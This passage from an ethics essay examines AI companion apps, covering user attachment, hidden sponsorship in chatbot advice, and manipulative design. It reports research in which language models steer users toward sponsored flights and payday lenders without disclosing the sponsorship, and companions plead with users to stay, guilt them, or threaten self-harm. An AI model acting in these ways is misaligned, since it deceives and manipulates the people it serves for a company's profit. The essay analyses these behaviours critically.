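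These figures describe the language of the posts, and no clinician assessed the people who wrote them. Reddit posters also likely use the apps more than average, and those who disliked an update had more reason to post about it. De Freitas suspects that the reactions reflect both the people, who may have fewer friends offline, and the design of the apps. He doesn't think attachment to an AI is a problem in itself, and says it can make people more resilient. In his view, the risk is that the company's decisions can then hurt them.

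An update can be justified even if users grieve over it. Protecting children is a good reason to change a product, and a less flattering chatbot may give better advice. But the users had no say beforehand and little power afterwards. The Decoder reports that thousands of people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option but later scheduled its final shutdown for February 2026. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that no platform had deliberately designed how these relationships end, although updates and shutdowns keep ending them.

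Many users blame the company, not the companion. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a summary of the same research on OpenAI's forum, describes people who see the companion as separate from the company that hosts it. They may believe it still exists but the company has trapped or censored it. This belief lets a user distrust the company while still trusting the character. That distrust would do little to protect them if the company added paid recommendations to the character's replies.

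### A month of conversation

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used randomised trials to test whether a companion's design causes attachment. Forum posts can't show this, since people choose their own companions. Of the 3,534 people recruited in Britain, 2,028 talked with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

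Kirk and colleagues varied the strength of relationship-seeking behaviour in a language model, Llama-3.1-70B. This behaviour included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of investment in the user. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the researchers trained a "steering vector", a direction in those numbers that corresponds to the behaviour. They multiplied this vector by a number λ and added it to the model's internal state. The model was warmest at λ = 1, behaved as usual at λ = 0, and was cold and formal at λ = −1. Participants talked to one of five versions of the model. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or British policy, and varied whether the model could draw on their earlier chats.

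The table compares all the relationship-seeking versions with all the relationship-avoiding ones in the four-week trial.

| Outcome | Difference with relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| Engaging to talk to | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| Helpful | +0.2 points, not significant |
| Felt connected and understood | +10.3 points |
| Sad when conversations ended ("separation distress") | +6.0 points |
| Relied on the AI | +2.7 points |
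| Comfortable disclosing personal information | +2.5 points |
| Saw the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Wanted AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

The warmer models' lead in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. But separation distress rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. Most of that rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. At the end, 44 percent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. The odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single conversation, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the two trials.

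Kirk and colleagues call this a separation of "wanting" from "liking", and class 23 percent of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. But they sorted people by whether each measure went up or down, so chance variation alone would put some people in every group. In the more informative randomised comparison, roughly one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the conversations were also personal, it was one more for every 11.

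The effects are modest, and using an assigned chatbot for a few minutes a day is very different from spending a year with a companion of one's own. Because everyone talked to an AI at least once, the trial can't show how four weeks of conversation affects well-being compared with none. Making the model warmer brought no measurable gain in emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that they missed out on a benefit rather than suffering direct harm.

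A companion's warmth is weak evidence that its advice deserves trust. The researchers changed one number and made people feel better understood and more inclined to see the model as a friend, but people didn't find it any more helpful. Warmth also partly explained the impression of being remembered, since people whose model had no access to earlier chats still thought it more personalised if it sought a relationship.

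### Attachment or misplaced trust?

Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to attachment. Psychologists traditionally look for four signs: staying close to someone, distress at separation, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to explore the world. De Freitas argues that companion users show all four. *Human-AI attachment*, a review of the field, reports that other scholars think much of the research has drifted from the classic definition. It also describes a stricter standard that some researchers use, under which a person has a robust attachment to an AI when she seeks it out while upset, becomes very distressed if separated from it, and consistently finds safety or comfort in it.

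Part of the difficulty is measuring dependence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* found eight studies of emotional dependence on AI. Only three measured it as attachment, and the others borrowed ideas from addiction research. Some questionnaires also may not distinguish emotional from practical dependence, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, so someone who misses her companion and someone who can't write a report without a chatbot could get similar scores.

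Strong bonds also seem to be less common than companion use. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) cites a survey in Britain and America in which nearly 80 percent of people aged 18 to 34 had used chatbots for companionship. Fewer than 10 percent of those aged 25 to 34 reported an emotional bond with an AI, and no other age group reported more. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversations that adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. It found behaviour linked to excessive emotional reliance, such as compulsive or exclusive use, in 63.2 percent of the conversations but only 9.8 percent of users' messages. Signs of harm appeared in 10.5 percent of the conversations.

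The evidence so far doesn't show attachment in the full sense for most users. This weakens some objections to commercial companions more than others. The objection that companies hold users captive, and can charge them for staying, requires evidence that many users would find it painful to leave. The objection to secret sponsorship requires much less evidence of attachment. Mara could have used her companion for a week, felt mildly fond of it and deleted it without regret. If she took its answer about boots as advice from someone with nothing to gain, her trust was still misplaced, and the company profited from it.

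Users may not trust their companions in Baier's sense at all, so even the claim that they misplace their trust needs evidence. On average, participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend, though the warmer models narrowed the gap. People may also confide in software because no person is listening, which doesn't require them to believe in anyone's goodwill. A user who confides for that reason might be annoyed to learn about a boot maker's fee, but she would have little reason to feel betrayed.

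This describes some users fairly, but it fits Mara less well because she asked for advice and acted on it, which takes more than the absence of a critical listener. Baier adds that trust is proper only if the trusted party has had a chance to accept it or warn against it. A companion company has that chance in every conversation. A warning might not be enough for valid consent, but a company that encourages Mara's trust and gives no warning can't easily claim that she was foolish to trust it.

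## Turning a system built to comfort into one that sells

A company can make a companion sell products without changing its personality. Developers steer a language model with a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. This prompt can set a companion's name and temperament, and it could also include an instruction to favour a certain brand whenever footwear comes up. The next evening, Mara would find the same character, and it would still remember her bad weeks at work.

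### How selling enters the conversation

Companies can also keep the selling separate from the model. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which the model first writes an ordinary reply and an auction then places finished ads in gaps between passages. The platform can check and label these ads. Advertisers bid on broad "genres", such as hotels or airlines, and never see the chat. To estimate what a gap is worth to an advertiser, the platform multiplies the advertiser's bid on each genre by the probability that the genre fits the surrounding text, then adds up the results.

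If Mara is planning a walk, the probability for outdoor equipment rises, and so does the boot maker's chance of winning the gap. The estimate is rough because the text doesn't contain everything that affects an ad's value. Xu and colleagues give the user's budget and mood as examples. A companion that has heard about both for a year could supply much of the missing information.

Other designs let the model work the ad into its own sentences, where it can be hard to recognise. When Xu and colleagues surveyed 48 people in April 2025, 31 found ads in chatbot replies unacceptable and two found them acceptable. Respondents' most common worry was whether they could still trust the answers.

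With blended ads, the model that listens to Mara also chooses which product to mention, when and in what words. It can use what it remembers about her to work out what she might buy. The sensitivity to her mood that lets it comfort her at the right moment also helps it pick a moment to sell. In *Advertising is Coming to AI. It's Going to Be a Disaster*, Barcay (2025), who runs the Center for Humane Technology, says that a caring therapist and a skilled con artist rely on the same understanding of people. Barcay imagines a young woman asking a chatbot how to impress at a job interview. It tells her to think about her clothes first. That may be good advice, or the chatbot may have raised the subject because fashion retailers pay more for ads than career counsellors do. The reply names no brand, so there is no obvious place for an ad label.

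An AI companion may be able to exploit its users without doing so. Doctors know enough to harm their patients, but patients trust them anyway, partly because doctors have nothing to gain from harming them. The case against a companion that sells to its users therefore depends on what its company would gain by exploiting them.

### A conflict of interest comes before any bad advice

Someone has a conflict of interest if others trust her to judge on their behalf and she has another interest that tends to distort her judgement. A 2009 report by the American Institute of Medicine defines it as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence, so whether she has a conflict doesn't depend on what she decides. A judge who owns shares in one of the companies in a lawsuit has a conflict from the first day of the trial, even if she rules correctly. Courts remove her from the case without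 waiting to find out whether she is biased, because nobody could easily tell, perhaps not even the judge.

The company behind Mara's companion has a conflict of interest from the day it agrees to take the boot maker's money, even if every recommendation so far has been the one she would have got anyway. Engineers could run the lost-sale test and find no distortion, but the conflict would remain, and next month's contract might pay more.

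The workshop participants in *Queering the Audits* saw this conflict in their imaginary chatbot, which was both a source of support and an advertising platform. Users couldn't tell whether a recommendation was meant to help them or to advertise something. Participants also worried that the chatbot might steer queer users towards hostile or exploitative spaces, and leave out or play down communities that would support them. Users can't object to this bias if they never hear about those communities.

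A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has a legal duty to act in someone else's interest. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that the law doesn't apply this duty to conversational AI, and proposes that designers adopt it. A fiduciary agent with a conflict of interest would have to disclose it, remove it or refuse to act. These options show that having a conflict doesn't in itself wrong anyone, since people often acquire one through no fault of their own and deal with it honestly. We therefore need a further argument to show that the company wrongs Mara.

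### An argument against using confidences to sell

The argument has four premises:

1. The company invited Mara's confidences by offering her comfort.
2. Information carries the norms of the setting in which a person gives it.
3. Using confidences to sell breaks the norms of a setting meant for comfort.
4. Anyone who breaks the norms under which he received a confidence wrongs the person who confided, even if she loses nothing.

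It follows that the company wrongs Mara if it uses her confidences to sell her boots, however good the boots are.

**The invitation** is easy to establish for a companion that asks about its user's worries unprompted, but harder for a general assistant, whose users often confide without encouragement. Mara's remark that she couldn't face the next day is a confidence, but her shoe size, which she would tell any shop assistant, is not.

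The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that norms govern how information is shared, a view she calls contextual integrity. In her view, privacy means that information moves as people in that setting expect, not that it stays secret. The norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's depression but may not tell the patient's employer.

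Nissenbaum's account, like Greenspan's, is hard to apply here partly because AI companions are too new to have settled norms. But Nissenbaum allows new practices if they serve the setting's purposes at least as well as the old ones. Timing a sales offer to Mara's low mood would fail that standard, because the offer doesn't comfort her.

The other difficulty is that her account is mainly about information passing between people. In Xu and colleagues' auction, the boot maker never learns that Mara exists. But suppose a therapist keeps all of a client's secrets and uses what the client has said about her appearance to sell her face cream. The client would feel betrayed even though nobody else had learned anything. The second premise therefore has to cover how people use information as well as who receives it. This extension seems reasonable, but it goes beyond the idea that gives the premise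 its authority.

The claim that selling breaks the norms needs qualifying. If Mara mentions that she dreads walking in the rain, an unpaid companion might suggest waterproof boots, as a friend would. The company breaks the norms when it uses what she confided to make a sale.

**Wrongs without loss** are familiar. If you read a friend's diary without asking, put it back and never mention it, you have wronged her, even though she might have let you read it. Whether Mara could consent in advance to being sold to is a separate question.

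With these changes the argument seems sound, but it covers less than its conclusion suggests. It clearly shows that version 4 is wrong, where the company times its offer for Mara's most distressed evening. It doesn't count against version 2, where she asks about boots and gets a labelled answer, as long as the answer draws only on her question and the sort of thing she would tell a shop. It also has little bearing on version 3, where her main complaint is the hidden fee.

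### Access, friends and subscriptions

Companies can reply that advertising pays for people who can't subscribe. The objection is serious, but companies can limit the cost of free users in other ways. Ji and colleagues report that when OpenAI launched ads in February 2026, users could avoid them by paying or by accepting fewer free messages each day. Fewer messages would be a real loss for someone who needs to talk at one in the morning, though perhaps a smaller one than having to confide in a system that looks for chances to sell.

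The need for access justifies showing ads to free users, but not choosing those ads from what users have confided. A company can earn money by showing an ad for boots beside a conversation about boots, without drawing on anything confided. This may earn less than a targeted ad, and a company that defends targeting as necessary for access should be able to say how much less. It would also have to show that the free service is still worth having once its advice favours sponsors.

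The next objection is that friends also use what they know about each other to recommend products, but friends don't normally collect a fee. Home sales parties come closest, since the hostess invites her friends to buy kitchenware or cosmetics and receives a reward if they do. Jonathan Frenzen and Harry Davis studied these parties in 1990 and found that guests with closer ties to the hostess were more likely to buy, so the friendship itself helped to sell the product. Most guests accept this, and some enjoy it. Unlike a companion that sells, these parties keep the selling separate from the rest of the friendship. Guests know before they arrive that it is a sales party, it ends after a couple of hours, and they can see the same friend the next week without being sold anything.

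Defenders of advertising also point out that subscriptions create a conflict of their own, because the company wants Mara to renew whether or not that is good for her. But a company funded by subscriptions has to please Mara, who can judge for herself whether the conversations are worth $10 a month. A sponsored company also has to please the boot maker, and Mara can't see what it does for the boot maker. Still, the four premises apply to subscriptions too. If the company offered her an upgrade on a bad evening because lonely users are more willing to pay, it would be using what she confided to sell to her. The objection is therefore a reason to be stricter about subscriptions, not more lenient about advertising.

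### What professions do about it

Medicine and psychotherapy have long dealt with similar conflicts. The American Medical Association's code of ethics lets doctors sell health-related products from their offices if they disclose their financial interest, tell patients that they can buy equivalent products elsewhere, and limit sales to what patients need immediately, such as crutches. The code discourages almost all sales of goods unrelated to health, such as hiking boots, even if the goods are excellent.

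Psychologists have rules about dual relationships, in which a therapist is also a client's employer, business partner or friend. The American Psychological Association tells its members to avoid a second relationship if it could reasonably be expected to impair their judgement or to exploit or harm the client. This allows a therapist in a small town to buy bread from a client who runs the only bakery, but probably not to recruit that client to sell cosmetics.

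Both codes regulate the conflict of interest itself, whether or not anyone has shown that it led to bad advice. Some evidence supports this approach. In 1990, Bruce Hillman and colleagues compared doctors who had imaging equipment in their own practices with doctors who sent patients to radiologists. For similar complaints, those with their own equipment ordered scans about four times as often. Some of them may have bought the equipment because they expected to need it, so money may not explain all of the difference. But probably few of these doctors thought they were ordering scans for profit.

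Companion companies can object that, unlike doctors, they aren't licensed and their users don't depend on them for expert treatment. This is a good reason not to adopt all the medical rules. The rule on dual relationships is harder to dismiss. It exists largely because clients confide and become dependent, and companions encourage users to confide.

### What models do when a company favours a sponsor

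Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 language models book flights for a company that earned a commission from certain airlines. The system prompt suggested favouring those airlines without requiring it. Each model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a cheaper one, usually about half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

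Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. The models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off (64 percent) than to those who seemed poor (49 percent).

In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues estimated what drove these choices with a standard model of decision-making:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γrc₁)

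Here c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ the price of the other, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ turns the sum into a probability. A high α means the model leans towards the sponsor regardless of the amounts of money involved, β measures how much the cost to the customer matters, and γ how much the company's commission matters. Most models leaned substantially towards the sponsor and responded to the customer's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the commission.

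*Just Ask for a Table*, a reproduction from May 2026, found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent changed the model's recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed them by about 80 points. The model mostly followed the suggestion unless the customer looked too poor to pay.

Wu and colleagues also had users ask to book a particular unsponsored flight. Many models brought up the sponsored alternative anyway. They told no detectable lies about either flight, but on average failed to mention the sponsorship in 65 percent of the replies that raised the alternative. Even Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the models most protective of users elsewhere, almost never mentioned the sponsorship. Another AI model judged the replies, and the rates depend heavily on which model is the judge. In the reproduction,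 one judge found hidden sponsorship in 5 percent of 1,000 replies, while another found it in 34 percent of the same replies.

The most worrying result concerns payday loans, short-term loans at very high cost. Users in financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt included an instruction to promote certain lenders if "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten models tested suggested the lenders at least 60 percent of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1 percent of trials. In the reproduction, ten openly available models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 trials, and two OpenAI models did so in all 200. Users are likely to tell a companion about money trouble early, often when they are too upset to compare lenders.

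*Just Ask for a Table* then tested whether users could protect themselves by adding a short request to the flight question. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the user added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
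| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Having users ask for a table worked better than anything tried from the company's side. Telling GPT-4o to serve only the customer cut its sponsored recommendations from 45 to 26 percent, while asking for a table cut them to zero. The paper concludes that teaching people to make such requests is the strongest remedy it measured.

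That conclusion is too hopeful for companions. The request that worked best also told the model to choose by price, which is enough to decide between two comparable flights but not between boots, which have to fit. The request that worked least well asked the model to be on the user's side, which Mara already assumes her companion is. She would also have to suspect a sponsor before asking for a table. The researchers didn't try the requests on the payday loans, and they doubt that better-informed users would solve that problem.

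None of these experiments involved a companion, a long relationship or a model that a company had trained to sell. The newest models in Wu and colleagues' tests date from late 2025, and their successors may behave differently. But the experiments show that even a mild suggestion in a system prompt can distort advice, and that the result depends heavily on the model. Claude's refusal to promote payday lenders also shows that a model can decline a sponsor's request, so a company can't blame the technology if its companion complies with one.

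### Who manipulates Mara if nobody meant to?

In those experiments, a person wrote the sentence that favoured the sponsor, but nobody did in version 6 of the boots example. The company rewards its model when a conversation leads to a purchase, and training strengthens whatever the model did beforehand. The model may learn to make offers after a user's bad day, if users buy more readily then, or to say that a refusal would hurt it. Barcay warns that models trained on advertising revenue will develop tactics that no engineer designed. He doesn't document a case, so version 6 is still a prediction.

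If manipulation requires an intention to mislead or pressure someone, nobody manipulates Mara. That is hard to accept when the messages she receives may be identical to those in versions 4 and 5. Requiring intention would also reward companies for not finding out what their systems had learned.

Marcia Baron argued in 2014 that recklessness can be enough for manipulation. A manipulator may aim only to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. A reckless person, in the usual legal sense, knows about a serious risk and takes it without good reason. This fits a large company well. Somebody there chose to reward sales, and it would be difficult to claim in 2026 that nobody knew such a reward could train a model to exploit users' weak moments. A small developer who installs another firm's advertising system without understanding it may be careless, but isn't reckless if unaware of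 the risk.

In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) argues that indifference to showing people reasons is enough to make an influence manipulative, even if nobody is aware of it. Klenk looks at the influence's function rather than anyone's intention. A subscription that is hard to cancel serves to keep customers, whatever its designers intended. Likewise, Mara's offer comes when it does because that timing sells, not because it helps show her reasons to buy.

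Klenk's standard describes version 6 accurately, but it may also classify harmless systems as manipulative. Suppose a companion with no sponsors learned to explain boots clearly because users rated clear explanations highly. It would give good advice because such advice had pleased people, so by this standard even version 1 might be manipulation. Klenk accepts that avoiding such a broad verdict on generative AI is a key challenge for his view.

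Others think **machines manipulate only in a looser sense**. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, a 2022 collection edited by Jongepier and Klenk, Jessica Pepp and three co-authors suggest we might speak as if machines could manipulate us even if they literally can't. Another chapter, by Massimiliano Cappuccio and two colleagues, treats some online manipulation as emergent, meaning it arises from a whole system and can't be traced to one person's intentions. Both ideas let us describe what happens to Mara as manipulation without claiming that the software intends it, but they leave open who is to blame.

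In his 2022 chapter, Klenk distinguishes being manipulated from manipulating. He imagines a production of *Othello* in which Iago turns out to be a robot. Othello's jealousy would be just as much a product of manipulation, whatever was or wasn't going on inside Iago. Klenk proposes that a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. The injustice must be essential to the explanation. He contrasts this with an example from the philosopher David Enoch, in which a hostage comes to love the piano because there was one in the cellar. The kidnapping led to her love of music, but she wasn't manipulated into it.

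Klenk's proposal has the odd result, which he accepts, that a city's low bridges manipulate the residents they keep from reaching a public beach. Most people would say that the bridges exclude them. On his account, we also can't tell whether Mara was manipulated until we know whether she suffered an injustice. By the argument about confidences, she did, because the company used what she told it in distress to time an offer. If she bought the boots because of that timing, she was manipulated on Klenk's account, even if nobody manipulated her. If she would have bought the same pair on Saturday anyway, the injustice doesn't explain her purchase, though she can still complain about how the company used her confidences.

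Baron seems to give the best answer to who manipulates Mara. The people who chose to reward sales, knew what that might teach the model and didn't check are manipulating her through it. The model manipulates her only in the looser sense, because there is nobody in it to hold responsible. If the company took reasonable care, for example by keeping signs of distress out of the sales system and testing when its offers arrived, and these safeguards still failed to stop the model, nobody manipulated her. Klenk's account explains why she would still have a complaint.

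A company can usually find out whether its system's offers track users' distress. It can use its conversation and sales records to compare the offers users received on their worst evenings with those they received on ordinary ones. If it finds that distress predicts the offers and leaves the system running, it is choosing the timing, as in version 4.

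## When the companion sells the relationship itself

A companion that never mentions boots can still influence what Mara spends by getting her to renew, upgrade or stay long enough to use up her free messages. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) points out that many companion platforms earn their money from subscriptions and premium features, not from selling user data to advertisers.

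Every reply uses computing power that the company pays for, so a longer conversation is profitable only if it leads to an advert, an upgrade or a renewal. None of these can happen once the user has gone, so the moment she says goodnight matters commercially.

### What companions reply to a goodbye

In a working paper covered in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), Julian De Freitas and two colleagues found that nearly a quarter of users of three companion apps announced that they were leaving, though they didn't have to. This gives the software a last chance to keep them.

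The researchers then tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellness. They collected 200 replies from each app to a simulated user's goodbyes. A GPT model wrote the user's side of a short conversation, and after four exchanges the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers then sorted the replies into six manipulative tactics.

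By the revised paper's counts, 374 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish (37.4 percent) used at least one tactic. The rate was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.AI and 13.5 percent for Chai. Some early coverage gave a higher overall rate, such as the 43 percent in Tangermann's *Harvard Research Uncovers the Emotional Tactics Behind AI Chatbots*, which apparently came from an earlier draft. With Flourish included, the rate is 31 percent of all 1,200 replies.

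Flourish used none of the tactics, which shows that an app can talk to people about their feelings without pleading with them to stay. The other companies therefore can't call the pleading an unavoidable side effect of the technology. In one conversation in *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for companions, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also lets a user leave without any pressure. But Flourish's record doesn't prove that anyone at the other companies designed the pleading. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether it comes from developers' instructions or from training, and a model could also have picked it up from romantic fiction. Whatever the source, a company that knows about the pleading and does nothing has chosen to let it continue.

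### What keeps people talking

The researchers ran three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then sent a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of five tactics from the apps. People could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. The table shows how common each tactic was among the apps' manipulative replies (some used more than one) and how people responded to it in the experiment.

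| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Average time after goodbye | Average messages after goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
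| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had said nothing | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

Harvard Gazette reports that the tactics increased engagement up to 14-fold, but the baseline was close to zero. After the most effective tactic, the promise of one more thing, people stayed 82 seconds longer on average and wrote about 15 more words. They were paid participants who said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so the experiment doesn't show how long the same tactic would keep someone who was tired and wanted to go to bed. A company with millions of users might still value an extra minute from each.

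People seem to have stayed out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. The second experiment compared the "one more thing" line with a polite goodbye among 1,160 people. The line raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 and left enjoyment almost unchanged. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. In the first experiment, all five tactics also made some people angry enough to write back, which added messages but not time. The evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence that the tactics worked, because the experiments randomly assigned the companion's replies but not people's feelings.

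Some people wrote back simply to be polite. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied to a chatbot's manipulative farewell. Three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43 percent answered courteously. One assured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

Guilt explained none of the effect, which isn't surprising after only 15 minutes with an unfamiliar companion. It may well matter more after a year. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes Replika users who feel "guilt and shame" about deleting an account or leaving it idle, and companions that say this hurts them.

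### What it costs the company

In the third experiment, 1,137 people read one exchange from an invented app and rated their reactions out of 100. Their intention to stop using such an app averaged 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after "I exist solely for you" and 74 after the grabbed arm. The last two replies also made people more willing to warn others about the app and more likely to say its maker deserved a lawsuit. The promise of one more thing, which had kept people longest, had no significant effect on any of these ratings.

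In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are bad at noticing this kind of manipulation. But participants did rate the line as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye when they read it, so perhaps people notice it and don't much mind. The participants were stating intentions about a fictional app, and real customers may behave differently. Still, a company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would have reason to drop the pleading and keep the hook.

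### Companions that resist being left

A few messages on a new account can't show how a companion treats someone who has been with it for months. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had become romantically involved with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared chat excerpts in response to prompts about particular moments, such as a bedtime conversation. Some had used Replika or Character.AI, and others had used general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

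Many of these companions asked for reassurance. When one young man said he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A woman's companion repeatedly asked her in the mornings whether she really loved him. When another woman tried to leave a possessive character, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat scared her so much that she is afraid to try another AI relationship. The character was user-made and based on someone with a mental illness in a book she hadn't read, so the threat may have been consistent with the role. Even so, the platform had no safeguard that stopped the threat.

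Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns". They define them as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interests and not their own. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, had listed seven kinds earlier in 2026:

- baiting users into arguments
- isolating them from other people
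- manufacturing intimacy
- endlessly coaxing them to continue
- soliciting care
- validating them excessively
- making them doubt their own judgement

The idea is useful because most of these patterns exploit inclinations that serve people well elsewhere. Wanting to make up after a quarrel keeps friendships going. One of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed had an AI boyfriend who blocked her when they argued, and she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay for more.

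That case is the clearest link to money in either paper. Hiniker and colleagues suggest how a company could profit from each pattern, but much of this is conjecture, such as an imagined advertising campaign for a premium companion who shares her darkest secrets. The interviews can't show how common the patterns are, because there were only 16 participants, who chose which chats to share and some of whom had already posted about their relationships online. They also don't show that any company planned the quarrels. The definition doesn't require a plan, which makes it easier to apply to trained systems, but somebody still has to judge whether staying was against the user's interests.

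### Upgrades at intimate moments

Companies more clearly control what appears on a payment screen. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) tested five companion apps in November 2025, following a script from first login to cancelling a subscription. Paradot told the user it was creating memories, then showed an upgrade offer when the user tapped to see them. Replika displays the user's own character in the background of its subscription screens. Replika, Linky and Paradot give the relationship a level, as in a video game, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy".

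The researchers also told each character that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!", and said it valued their friendship and would miss them deeply. HiWaifu's character sent a slightly reproachful message and walked away. These were single replies to new users, so they show only that such messages occur.

*AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examines 800 Google Play Store reviews that accused Replika's chatbot of sexual harassment. In 93 of them, users objected that the chatbot had started a romantic or sexual conversation and the app had then asked them to subscribe to continue it. Some received a blurred photo followed by an advert for the premium plan. One was offered lingerie pictures at the seventh message because the AI "missed me". Harassment complaints never exceeded 3 percent of a month's reviews, and they fell sharply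 after Replika restricted sexual content in early 2023.

In January 2025, three advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, to investigate Replika's maker. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) accuses the company of deceptive marketing and product design. Encode called Replika a "manipulative platform". These are campaigners' accusations, not a regulator's findings.

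Charging for intimate features isn't wrong in itself. Paradot could have told its users at the start that viewing memories costs money, and they could have decided calmly whether to pay. It's harder to defend a product that starts an intimate exchange in order to interrupt it with a price. The company has then chosen to make the user decide while she is curious, aroused or in the middle of a quarrel.

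### Judging the tactics

The promise of one more thing fits the view that manipulation is hidden influence, because it works best when the user doesn't ask why the companion has suddenly thought of something. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation if they perceive a manipulative intention. The promise also tricks the user if nothing worth hearing follows.

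"I exist solely for you" resembles version 5 of the boots example, in which the companion says it would be hurt if Mara ignored its suggestion. The user can see what the line is for, so it isn't hidden influence. It is still manipulation under the other accounts, because it makes her choose between staying and feeling that she has abandoned someone. Most people's reactions seem to fit those accounts better. In the third experiment, people rated the line as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, and they blamed the company more for it than for the curiosity hook.

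Some participants, however, stayed only to tell the chatbot off. Barnhill's definition requires manipulation to succeed, so by that definition these people were perhaps merely annoyed. The company still got its extra messages. The chatbot seems best compared to Greenspan's flustered colleague, who is still intruding after you have seen through him.

### Can a companion say "I'll miss you"?

Hardly anyone objects when a friend says "I'll miss you" at the airport. It's true, and it gives you a reason to visit again soon, because her sadness matters. She may well say it while helping you with your suitcase. If she said it every time you went to bed, or only when you mentioned your other friends, you would begin to feel managed, even if she meant it.

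When a companion says the same thing, it is false as far as anyone knows, because the software isn't waiting for Mara between conversations. If it does suffer at every goodbye, the company should urgently change the product rather than make Mara responsible for comforting it.

But a false sentence doesn't have to deceive anyone. An actor who says he can't live without Juliet isn't lying to the audience. If Mara understands "I'll miss you" as a character's line, it can be innocent, as long as the companion accepts that she is leaving and asks nothing of her. By this standard, the companion can say "Sleep well, I'll miss you" but not "Don't go, I'll miss you", which asks her to stay.

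The company's reason for keeping the line also matters. To find it, we can adapt the lost-sale test and ask whether the company would keep the line if it made people leave sooner. A company that included the line because users like a warm goodnight would keep it, while one that chose it by measuring how long people stayed would probably soon delete it.

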